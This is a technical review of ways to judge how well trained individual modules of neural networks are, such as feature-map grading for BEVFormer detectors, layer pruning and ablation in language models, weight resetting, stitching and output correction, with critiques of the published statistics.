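Developers already have the loss curve for their own runs, so a grade read from feature maps would be most useful for a backbone whose training history is unknown. The published test does not cover that case.

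### BEV-IFME: comparing features with the right answer

FMCE-Net gives the whole network one label at each checkpoint, so it cannot grade two successive modules differently. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this by comparing each module's features with a description of what is actually in the scene. They applied the method, BEV-IFME, to the image features and the bird's-eye-view features of the driving detector BEVFormer:

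1. Turn the human annotations of a scene into sentences.
2. Convert the sentences into vectors of 768 numbers with a pretrained language model, either GPT-2 or SBERT. The image features get one vector for each of the six cameras.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the module's feature maps for 12 epochs.
4. Train it for 6 more epochs with an additional loss, 1 − S, where S is the cosine similarity between the compressed features and the vector for the same scene's annotations.
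5. Use S as the module's grade.

The team saved each of the eight detectors at eight stages of training, three epochs apart, and graded both modules on a small version of nuScenes with 404 samples. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the eight grades and the eight detection scores, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The averages over the eight detectors were:

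| Module and language model | Mean grade S | Correlation with mAP | Correlation with NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features, SBERT | 0.8757 | 0.9075 | 0.8882 |
| Image features, GPT-2 | 0.8807 | 0.9570 | 0.9471 |
| Bird's-eye-view features, SBERT | 0.9983 | 0.9241 | 0.9164 |
| Bird's-eye-view features, GPT-2 | 0.99996 | 0.7773 | 0.7761 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.9387, but the 64 coefficients in their tables average about 0.887. Keeping only the better language model for each module gives 0.936, close to the reported figure. However, this chooses the language model by the result it is supposed to produce. The lowest coefficient is 0.37, for the bird's-eye-view features of VoV-SCA-RCF with GPT-2. They conclude that the image features track detection performance more closely than the bird's-eye-view features do, but this is true only with GPT-2, not with SBERT.

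The grades for the bird's-eye-view features are suspiciously high. A cosine similarity of 0.99996 corresponds to an angle of about half a degree, and that average includes detectors trained for only three epochs. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vectors all point in nearly the same direction. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the average cosine similarity between two random words in GPT-2's last layer is almost 1.

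If the same is true of the scene descriptions, the autoencoder can get a high grade without using the features at all. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the description vectors, each scaled to length 1, and let c be their average pairwise cosine similarity, counting each vector's similarity with itself. Their mean m has squared length c. An autoencoder that always outputs m then gets an average grade of

(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ · m / ‖m‖ = ‖m‖² / ‖m‖ = √c

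With c = 0.99992, this is 0.99996. To rule this out, the team would need to report the grade for a constant output or after shuffling the descriptions among scenes. BEV-IFME is in effect a nonlinear probe that predicts a sentence vector, so it needs the same kinds of controls as other probes.

A constant output alone would not make the grades rise during training, so the grades must contain some information about the features, but that information may not be about quality. The autoencoder trained on feature maps from all the stages together. Updates were smaller late in training, so the later checkpoints are probably similar to one another, and the autoencoder may fit them best because they make up most of its examples. Early checkpoints would then get lower grades because they are unusual.

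### How well does the training stage alone predict the score?

Two series that both rise over time will usually correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) revisits an example that the statistician Yule published in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages held in the Church of England correlated at 0.95 with the death rate in England and Wales. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that simple curves such as a straight line and a parabola appear correlated over short intervals. The numbers 1 to 8 correlate with their squares at 0.976, which is higher than all but two of the 64 coefficients for BEV-IFME.

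A fairer test is to compare the grade with the epoch baseline, which here is the stage number and requires no measurement of the features. A later paper from the group contains the necessary detection scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Functional Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Models via Feature Map Quality Scoring*, list the NDS of the same eight configurations at eight stages. For Res50-SCA-TSA, the values are:

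| Stage | NDS |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.44 |

Let t be the stage, with mean 4.5, and N the NDS, with mean 0.351. Their correlation is

r = Σ(t − 4.5)(N − 0.351) / √(Σ(t − 4.5)² × Σ(N − 0.351)²) = 1.235 / √(42 × 0.0373) ≈ 0.987

The four correlations between BEV-IFME's grades and NDS for this detector are 0.934, 0.944, 0.958 and 0.928. Counting the stages therefore tracks the detection score more closely than any version of the grade. The same calculation for all eight detectors gives:

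| Detector | Correlation of NDS with stage number | Correlations of NDS with the grade, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Res50-SCA-TSA | 0.987 | 0.928 to 0.958 |
| Res50-SCA-RCF | 0.993 | 0.766 to 0.974 |
| Res50-GKT-TSA | 0.981 | 0.726 to 0.943 |
| Res50-GKT-RCF | 0.986 | 0.861 to 0.935 |
| VoV-SCA-TSA | 0.964 | 0.855 to 0.974 |
| VoV-SCA-RCF | 0.909 | 0.370 to 0.931 |
| VoV-GKT-TSA | 0.970 | 0.743 to 0.958 |
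| VoV-GKT-RCF | 0.943 | 0.895 to 0.944 |

The stage number does better in 29 of the 32 comparisons, with an average of 0.967 against the grade's 0.882. Some of the differences are too small to matter, since the NDS values have only two decimal places and may come from different runs of the same design. Still, the published correlations are no evidence that the grade reflects anything beyond how far training has progressed.

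They do not prove the opposite either. The grade could still predict whether a checkpoint is better or worse than its stage would suggest. The partial correlation measures this by removing the trend over the stages from both series:

r(S, N | t) = (r(S, N) − r(S, t) r(N, t)) / √((1 − r(S, t)²)(1 − r(N, t)²))

For the best of the four versions on Res50-SCA-TSA, r(S, N) is 0.958 and r(N, t) is 0.987, but r(S, t), the correlation between the grade and the stage, is missing. If it were 0.97, the partial correlation between S and N, controlling for t, would be about 0.02, and the grade would add almost nothing beyond the stage. If it were 0.94, the partial correlation would be about 0.55, which would be worth investigating, although eight checkpoints are very few for such an estimate.

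*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) compared ways to predict how strongly ten language model checkpoints would respond to a small disturbance. Two simple baselines, the learning rate and the size of the updates, correlated with the response at 0.984 and 0.979, while an internal sensitivity score correlated at 0.640.

The way the group validated BEV-IFME also conflicts with its purpose. The group wants a module grade because the final detection score can hide a module's condition, yet it judged the grades by how well they correlated with that score. A grade that correctly identified a weak backbone in a detector with a high NDS would lower the correlation and count against the method.

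### FMQS: a grade based mostly on the final score

The 2025 paper that lists these detection scores goes further and builds them into the grade. Its Feature Map Quality Score (FMQS) compares every checkpoint with the best one, which is VoV-SCA-RCF at stage 7, with an NDS of 0.60:

FMQS = 0.8 × NDS / 0.60 + 0.2 × feature similarity

The first term is the same for a detector's image features and bird's-eye-view features, so only the remaining 20% of the score can distinguish the two modules. This makes the score a poor tool for finding the weaker one.

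FMQS can rank the best detector's backbone far below another one because of the modules that come after it. Suppose we attach an untrained bird's-eye-view module and head to the best detector's backbone. The NDS would be about 0. The image features would still be identical to the best detector's, so their similarity would be 1, and the backbone's FMQS would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With Res50-SCA-TSA at stage 8, the NDS is 0.44, so the backbone would get 0.8 × 0.44 / 0.60 ≈ 0.59 even if its feature similarity were 0.

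The similarity term averages two kinds of cosine similarity. One compares each channel's values over all positions with those of the same-numbered channel in the best detector. The other compares the list of channel values at each position. Both rely on channel 5 in one network corresponding to channel 5 in the other, but separately trained networks can store the same information in a different order or mixture, for the reasons given in the discussion of invertible matrices.

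Suppose a feature map has two channels and two positions. In the best detector, the channels are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another network has the same channels in reverse order, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both kinds of similarity are 0, although the next layer could work equally well with either order.

This may be less serious for detectors trained with the weight averaging that Dai and colleagues describe, because the four VoVNet detectors would start every round after the first with identical backbone weights. The SCA module would also have to work with the features of both backbones, which could lead the backbones to use the same channels for similar things. Zhang and colleagues train the detectors with this general approach, but they do not measure how well the channels match.

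But weight averaging makes the first term harder to defend. At stage 8, the four VoVNet detectors have NDS values from 0.55 to 0.59, so the first term ranges from about 0.73 to 0.79. If their backbones had the same weights three epochs earlier, much of this difference probably comes from the other modules.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict FMQS from a feature map. A small convolutional network converts the feature map into 512 numbers, and a pretrained text encoder from CLIP encodes the scene's annotations. A contrastive loss pulls the 512 numbers towards the encoded annotations of the same scene and away from those of other scenes. Another module predicts the score. On average, its predictions accounted for 85.5% of the variation in FMQS for the image features and 79.4% for the bird's-eye-view features.

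These results have the same weakness as FMCE-Net's. The team split the 404 samples into 323 for training and 81 for testing, but maps from all 64 checkpoints appear in both sets. A network that recognised the checkpoint could reuse the NDS it learned in training and get the first term of the formula exactly right.

### Training with the grade as a loss

Zhang and colleagues then used the grading network to train new detectors. They froze it and added a loss of 1 − FMQS, using the predicted score, to the ordinary detection loss. The improvement in NDS was:

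| Detector | Grades on both modules | Grade on image features only | Grade on bird's-eye-view features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res50-SCA-TSA | 4.46% | 5.72% | 5.74% |
| Res50-SCA-RCF | 7.36% | 5.54% | 5.42% |
| Res50-GKT-TSA | 7.15% | 4.94% | 6.07% |
| Res50-GKT-RCF | 4.84% | 5.58% | 3.55% |
| VoV-SCA-TSA | 3.02% | 1.52% | 1.48% |
| VoV-SCA-RCF | 1.32% | 1.58% | 1.63% |
| VoV-GKT-TSA | 0.70% | 2.24% | 2.36% |
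| VoV-GKT-RCF | 2.23% | 2.72% | 2.40% |
| Average | 3.89% | 3.73% | 3.58% |

Grading produced a gain in every test, which is useful whatever the grade measures. Grading both modules gave the largest gain for only three of the eight detectors, so the paper's claim that it is consistently better is wrong. The average gain from grading both was about 6% with ResNet-50 and 1.8% with VoVNet. ResNet-50 is the weaker backbone, so it may have had more to learn from a grade based on the best VoVNet detector.

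But higher accuracy doesn't show that the loss works by measuring maturity. The grading network learned from annotations and from the features of a stronger detector, and either could supply useful extra training. *BEVFormer v2* improved the same kind of detector by adding an ordinary detection loss to the image features, without grading anything. It would help to compare the maturity loss with an ordinary detection loss and with the loss from a grading network trained on randomly shuffled grades. If the shuffled version improved accuracy as much, the content of the grades could not explain the gain.

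In the fourth paper, *FMCE-Net++*, Zhu, Huang and He (2025) apply the idea to image classifiers. They acknowledge that the original FMCE-Net lacked thorough experimental validation. They attach a frozen FMCE-Net to a classifier's backbone and train the backbone to produce maps that FMCE-Net assigns to the last phase. The loss for one image is −log q, where q is the probability that FMCE-Net gives to that phase. The loss is 2.3 when q is 0.1 and about 0.1 when q is 0.9.

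They combine this convergence loss with the ordinary classification loss using a weight α. Their formula is

loss = (1 − α) × classification loss + α × convergence loss

The results table reverses the formula's convention, so a weight of 1 means ordinary training and a weight of 0 means training only on the convergence loss. The explanations in the text switch between the two conventions. The results make sense only under the table's convention, so the best settings, from 0.70 to 0.95, must give the convergence loss a share of 5 to 30%. Using those values in the formula would give it 70 to 95% instead.

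Zhu and colleagues tested five to seven mixtures of the two losses for each network and data set, with five random seeds for each:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Best mixture | Mixtures better than ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 99.28% | 99.41% | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 90.29% | 91.45% | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, FashionMNIST | 93.31% | 93.85% | 5 of 7 |
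| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 90.74% | 91.80% | 2 of 6 |
| ShuffleNet v2, MNIST | 99.35% | 99.51% | 5 of 5 |
| ShuffleNet v2, CIFAR-10 | 88.89% | 89.29% | 1 of 5 |
| ShuffleNet v2, FashionMNIST | 90.59% | 90.93% | 2 of 6 |
| ShuffleNet v2, CIFAR-100 | 89.72% | 90.28% | 1 of 6 |

The largest gain is 1.16 percentage points, for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.11 points for any mixture, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain that gain. However, 19 of the 45 mixtures did worse than ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the best mixture by its test accuracy. A developer would have to choose it using separate data and might gain less.

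The convergence loss also did not speed up training. The two accuracy curves the paper compares stay close for most of the run, and the new method moves ahead only in the later epochs.

When training used the convergence loss alone, accuracy fell to about 10% on all four data sets. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two losses need to be balanced, but it is very weak evidence because the classification head learns only from the classification loss. Without that loss, the head keeps its random starting weights, and the classifier would be close to guessing even if the backbone were excellent. Freezing the resulting backbone and training a new head on it would show what the convergence loss does to the features.

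The backbone might not do well, because the convergence loss rewards any feature map that FMCE-Net assigns to the last phase. A backbone that produced the same such map for every image would get a nearly perfect loss, even though the map would contain no information about the images.

The 10% figure also raises a question about the CIFAR-100 experiments. Guessing gets 10% right with ten classes, but CIFAR-100 has a hundred, so an untrained head should get about 1%. Both networks also had higher ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 should be considerably harder, with ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images for each. Both results would make sense if these runs had used only ten classes, but the paper gives no explanation. Its abstract also claims a gain of 1.08 points for ShuffleNet on CIFAR-100, while its table shows 0.56. Until someone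 resolves these discrepancies, the results on the other three data sets are better evidence for the method.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A test of any of these grades should start with training runs that the grading network has never seen. These runs should differ in their random seeds and learning-rate schedules, so that the same epoch does not always have the same loss. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) provides an example to follow. It predicts the behaviour of checkpoints from held-out groups of seeds, and it selects checkpoints in groups with similar training loss and weight size. A grading network that had only learned to estimate the loss would struggle to tell the checkpoints in such a group apart.

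The experimenter should also undertrain one module on purpose. BEVFormer could supply two opposite cases:

| Backbone | Later modules | Correct grade for the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for 3 epochs, then frozen | Trained for 24 epochs | Low |
| Trained for 24 epochs, then frozen | New, trained for 3 epochs | High |

The first detector might well have the higher NDS, because its later modules had time to compensate for the weak backbone. A grade that followed the final score would rank the backbones in the wrong order. The experimenter would need to confirm the difference between the backbones separately, for example by freezing each one and training the same new head on it for the same length of time.

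Dai and colleagues began with backbones that had already been trained in other driving detectors, so the backbones may have been quite mature even after three epochs. Much of the rise in NDS in their experiments could have come from the later modules, which would make NDS a particularly bad guide to the backbone. Starting the backbone from random weights would create a clearer contrast.

The bird's-eye-view module g outputs g(f(x)), so a weak backbone f can spoil the features even when g is well trained. A fair comparison would train several versions of g on the same frozen backbone, each for a different length of time. The group already saves its detectors at eight stages and has a library of interchangeable modules, so it has most of what it needs to run these tests.

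## What is learned by removing a module, swapping it or correcting its output?

Probes, statistics and grades only observe a module. An intervention changes it and leaves the rest of the network alone, so any change in the output must come from that module. The size of the change still depends on what takes the module's place, and different replacements answer different questions:

| Intervention | What takes the module's place | What the change in the score measures |
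|---|---|---|
| Removal (ablation) | Nothing, an average, or the output for another input | How much the network now relies on the module |
| Resetting | The module's own weights from before training | How much the network relies on what the module learned |
| Stitching | Another network's module and a small trained connector | Whether that module can do the same work, or do it better |
| Correction | The right output, supplied by a person or by annotations | How much the module's mistakes cost |

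### Three ways to remove a module

Zero ablation replaces a module's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, and resampled ablation replaces it with the module's output for a different, randomly chosen input.

Suppose a module passes on one number a, which is 12 for every cat and 8 for every dog, and that cats and dogs are equally common. The head gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(10 − a)), so it is 88% sure of the right answer each time. The average loss, −ln of the probability given to the right answer, is:

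| Ablation | Value the head receives | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 or 8, correctly | 0.13 |
| Mean | 10 | 0.69 |
| Resampled | 12 or 8, at random | 1.13 |
| Zero | 0 | 5.00 |

Zero ablation makes the head predict "dog" with near certainty for every picture. Most of the damage comes from losing the constant 10, which carries no information about the picture and could be replaced by a fixed number in the head. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the information about the input, so the head gives the two animals even odds. Resampling does more damage than mean ablation because half the time it gives the head evidence for the wrong animal.

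Zero ablation suits someone who wants to delete the module to save computation. Mean ablation is better for finding out what the module contributes about each input, but the average of many feature vectors may be one that no real input produces, and later modules can respond to it unpredictably. Resampled values are realistic on their own, but they may contradict what other modules pass on about the actual input.

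### Removing layers from language models

Each layer of a modern language model adds something to a running sum:

x_(k+1) = x_k + f_k(x_k)

Deleting layer k is therefore the same as zero-ablating f_k, and the next layer receives x_k unchanged. If f_k was small, the deletion may hardly affect the next layer.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the features entering a block of n layers and those leaving it, and removed the block with the smallest angle. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text. As they removed more layers, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed nearly flat until a threshold, then fell sharply to the level of guessing. The threshold was about 45 to 55% of the layers for the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for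 the Qwen models. The removable layers were mostly deep ones, but never the last.

Other tests of the same models gave different results. Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as soon as any layers were removed. The loss on ordinary text also rose steadily with every cut.

When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers but kept the last one, accuracy fell rapidly towards guessing. After healing, which is a little further training, this crude method did about as well as choosing layers by angle. Much of the initial damage was therefore a repairable mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. If a module is ablated without retraining, its measured importance includes that mismatch.

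Healing, or fine-tuning a model after pruning, restores some abilities less fully than others. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned them on answers written by the intact model. Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90% of its original performance on classification benchmarks but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. Full fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems raised a pruned Llama's test score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. A pruned Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% when intact.

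They also removed single layers to see which abilities were impaired. They tested arithmetic separately from the ability to write a long solution by asking questions such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama caused many errors even on this test. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to close parentheses when writing code. Mistral without layer 24 gave valid answers followed by rambling text, which hardly affected its task scores. The models could still summarise news articles after most of these removals.

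A layer may therefore look useless on one test and essential on another. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the objective and the data used to measure it, as well as on the model.

### Why so many layers look dispensable

One explanation is that the running sum grows with depth faster than the layers' contributions do, because most language models normalise the input to each layer but not the sum itself. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a sum of length 2 turns the sum by about 27 degrees, but the same addition turns a sum of length 20 by only about 3 degrees.

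Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models that differed only in their number of layers. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and called the layer effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. By this test, all 12 layers were effective in the 12-layer model, 15 in the 24-layer model and 18 in the 32-layer model. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's text gives the effective share for the 12-layer model as 0.75, which would be 9 layers. The deepest model still performed best, but only slightly better than the others.

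To study what the late layers do, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded the effect on every later layer. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly changed what the layers after it computed or what the model predicted for later tokens. Yet these layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines a prediction that the first half has already formed. That may be why Gromov's pruned models kept their MMLU scores, since accuracy, unlike the loss, doesn't change when the top answer stays the same.

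A mean ablation in the same paper is consistent with this. The team replaced all the features of one token at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an average over many mathematics problems. This changed the model's answer to an arithmetic question when the layer was in the first half of the network, but had little effect in the second half, because by then the model had already used the information from that token.

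In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose instead that most middle layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging. They fitted about 200 published training results and found that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls roughly as 1/depth, with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. If a pruned model behaved like one trained at the smaller depth, removing one of 32 layers would raise this part of the loss by about 3%, and removing half would double it. On this account, each layer looks dispensable because the others do much the same work, even if all are well trained.

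The evidence on which layers are redundant is also mixed. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers from models with 80 layers and found that, after the first layer, the damage increased with depth. Gromov's group reported the opposite, but they removed whole blocks and mostly measured question answering, while the later paper measured text-prediction loss without healing. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the early layers were the redundant ones in LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked text rather than writing from left to right. Much of these layers' apparent similarity came from a single outlying feature.

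The training method can change the pattern. According to *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models that start shallow and gain layers during training make more use of their later layers. A change to the normalisation meant to have the same effect instead concentrated computation in earlier layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares trained models with a null baseline and attributes the redundancy to the architecture rather than a fault in training. If so, a small removal score is poor evidence that a layer needed more training.

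### Copying a layer or changing the order

Two layers can be interchangeable in more than one sense. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes replacement, which copies layer j's weights into layer i's place, from interchange, which swaps the two layers. Suppose layer i adds u to the running sum and layer j adds v. If neither depends much on the other, their total contribution is still about u + v after an interchange, however different u and v are, but about 2v after a replacement.

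Garcia measured how much replacement and interchange each changed the model's predictions, then used these scores to decide which layers to delete. For Qwen3-8B, deletions based on replacement did several times more damage than those based on interchange. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods did equally well. Comparing features was a worse guide than interchange. For a single deletion from Qwen3-8B, using CKA (the similarity measure described earlier) led to removing layer 7, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%. Using interchange led to removing layer 17, which raised it by 2.5%. In the Pythia models, the gap between replacement and interchange grew during training, so a comparison made at an early checkpoint may not hold at the end of training.

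### Later layers that repair the damage

An ablation can understate a module's importance because later modules may compensate for its absence. Suppose module A adds 3 to the score of the right answer and module B, which comes later, adds 1, for a total of 4. When A is removed, B receives different features and adds 3 instead. The score falls only from 4 to 3, so A's measured effect is 1 although it contributed 3. Removing only B also lowers the score by 1, but removing both modules lowers it by 4, twice the sum of the separate effects.

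When a module is removed, later ones can partly compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model led a later one to contribute more. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) from models of several families and sizes. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete, and it varied a lot from one input to the next. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining signal.

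To measure self-repair, one can remove A while holding the outputs of all later modules at their values from the intact run. In the example, the score then falls by 3. The difference between this drop and the drop from ordinary ablation, 2, is the amount that B repaired. The vision-language models that rebuilt missing context after damage to their encoder show self-repair on a larger scale.

### Returning a layer to its initial weights

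Removing a layer takes away everything it contributes, including what a layer with random weights would have contributed. To isolate what the layer learned, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its weights from before training, left the other layers unchanged and did not retrain the network. In their paper, *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, they call a layer "critical" if resetting it ruins the network's performance and "ambient" if resetting it makes almost no difference.

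In a small classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 256 units, only the first layer was critical. Resetting any other layer to its initial random weights did little harm, but giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. The other layers had evidently adapted to the particular random values that layer started with. More layers became critical when the network was narrower or the task harder.

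In residual networks, where blocks add to a running sum as in language models, the critical layers were spread through the network. Zhang, Bengio and Singer compared three treatments of all the blocks except the first in each stage of the network. They reset the blocks one at a time after training, froze them all at their random weights from the start, or left them all out and trained what remained. The figures are error rates:

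| Network and data | Intact | One block reset, average | All frozen | All left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

The last column is the same for both networks on each data set because leaving out these blocks turns them into the same small network.

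On ImageNet, resetting one block of ResNet-152 lowered performance by 0.68 points on average, but freezing all of these blocks at their random initial values throughout training lowered it by 4.01 points. Ambient layers are those that can be reset one at a time with little harm. Resetting all of them at once generally did serious damage, although about half the layers could be reset together if chosen carefully. The paper also suggests that ImageNet networks need the frozen blocks' random transformations, because removing the blocks hurt performance more than freezing them. That was true of ResNet-152, but ResNet-50 did better with the blocks removed than with them frozen.

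It is tempting to conclude that an ambient layer is undertrained, since its trained weights are no better than random ones. But at least three different situations give that result:

- The layer has barely changed, and more training would improve it.
- The layer has barely changed because the task needs nothing more from it.
- The layer has learned something useful that other layers also supply.

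Only the first is undertraining. The table suggests that the second or third is more common on CIFAR-10, where training all these blocks of ResNet-152 gained only 0.63 points over leaving them random. The distance a layer's weights have moved doesn't show whether the layer is undertrained either. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found no clear relation between distance and robustness in their digit classifier, and *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) notes that in their image classifiers the later layers often changed a lot and could still go back to their starting values. A critical layer may also be undertrained, because resetting it only compares its current weights with its old ones and doesn't measure how much they could still improve.

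### Criticality in transfer learning

A full reset is a rather blunt test. Module criticality, a later refinement, measures how far back a module can go and how much noise it can tolerate on the way. Let θ₀ be the module's initial weights and θ₁ its trained weights. The experimenter moves the module to θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), adds random noise of size σ, and looks for the smallest value of

α² ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² / σ²

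at which the network's average loss stays below a chosen limit. If the trained weights are a distance of 10 from the initial ones, a module that needs α = 0.9 and tolerates only σ = 0.1 scores 8,100. One that needs α = 0.3 and tolerates σ = 0.5 scores 36.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) extended this to image networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on chest X-rays or other kinds of images, such as clip art and quick drawings. Modules closer to the output were more critical, which fits the common view that early layers hold general features and later ones adapt to the task. For a fine-tuned network, θ₀ is the module's weights after ImageNet training, so a low score means that the module needed little further adaptation, though it may have needed a great deal of training on ImageNet.

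They also fine-tuned from successive ImageNet checkpoints. ImageNet accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate fell, but the checkpoints just before and just after each jump were about equally good for fine-tuning. How long pre-training kept helping depended on the target images. For quick drawings, final accuracy stopped improving with checkpoints from epoch 10 onwards, while for photographs and clip art it improved until about epoch 60.

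### Joining the layers of two networks

Resetting compares a module with its own past. Stitching compares it with a module from another network. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used the following procedure:

1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze both.
2. Join the first k layers of B to the layers of A after layer k, with a small trainable connector between them.
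3. Train only the connector, on the original task.
4. Subtract A's error from the error of the joined network. The result is the stitching penalty.

If B≤k stands for B's early layers, A>k for A's later ones and s for the connector, the penalty is

min over s of error(A>k ∘ s ∘ B≤k) − error(A)

where ∘ means that each part takes the output of the part to its right. A negative penalty means that B's early layers serve A better than A's own. For image networks the connector applied the same linear map at every position, so it could reorder, rescale or mix features but not do much computation. As a check, the team stitched in the early layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the connector could not do the work by itself. Fine-tuning all of A's later layers instead would have been useless as a test, because it can do well even on top of an untrained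 network.

Stitching together two networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. Networks trained without labels could also be stitched to a network trained with labels, with penalties of up to 5 points. For one such pair, CKA similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, although the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

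Bansal and colleagues found that better early layers improved a weaker network. When they joined early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images to a network trained on 10,000, the combined network had a lower error than the one trained on 10,000. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, and layers from epoch 160 improved the network from epoch 80. The number of training images made little difference to the first few layers but a large difference to the middle ones.

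This suggests that a developer can directly test whether a module had room to improve by stitching its version from a later checkpoint into the earlier network and seeing whether the error falls. Because the connector adds some training, the fair comparison is with the earlier network's own module, stitched back in with a new connector. The test is possible only after the longer training, so it can check a maturity score but not replace one.

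A successful stitch does not mean that the two modules have similar features. Smith, Mannering and Marcu, in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), stitched together networks that relied on very different cues, and even joined clusters of random noise to trained image classifiers. Suppose the donor module passes on only the class of the image, as ten numbers of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. A linear connector can turn each class into a typical feature vector for that class, and the later layers will then classify every image correctly. The stitching penalty is zero even though all information about colour, position and pose is missing. Comparing the donor with an untrained network doesn't reveal this problem, because the untrained network's features don't separate the classes so neatly. A low penalty therefore shows that a module supplies enough information for the tested task, but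 the module may still fail at another.

### Correcting one module's output

Correcting a module's output shows how much better the system would be if that module made no mistakes, which is usually what a developer most wants to know. The experimenter replaces the module's output with the correct one, passes it to the next module and measures how much the system improves.

Consider a captioning system in which f lists the objects in a picture and g writes a sentence from the list. To correct f, a person writes the list. To correct g, a person who cannot see the picture writes the best sentence from the list that f supplied. Out of 100 pictures, suppose that:

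- both modules do their part properly on 40
- only f fails on 5
- only g fails on 5
- both fail on 50, perhaps because crowded scenes are hard to recognise and hard to describe

The system gets 40 captions right. Correcting f alone raises this to 45, as does correcting g alone, but correcting both raises it to 100. Whichever module we correct first adds 5 correct captions, and the other then adds 55. Averaging over the two orders gives each module 30, but that is a convention for sharing the credit. Of the 60 captions gained, 50 require both corrections, and no experiment can divide those 50 between the modules. A developer who tested each correction separately would conclude that neither module was worth improving.

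In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues tested the effect of correcting each component of a real image captioning system. The first component recognised words that fit the image, the second composed candidate sentences, and the third ranked them. Human workers simulated repairs to each component, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected data to see how the captions changed. They found that later components could amplify or suppress an earlier mistake, which makes it hard to tell from the final caption which component caused an error.

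Improvements to a module are usually imperfect, and an imperfect improvement can make the whole system worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues call this a self-defeating improvement in *Fixes That Fail* (2021) and demonstrate it in a system that estimates distances from the images of two cameras, then uses those distances to detect cars and pedestrians. A better distance model sometimes led to worse detection, even after they retrained the detector on the better model's output.

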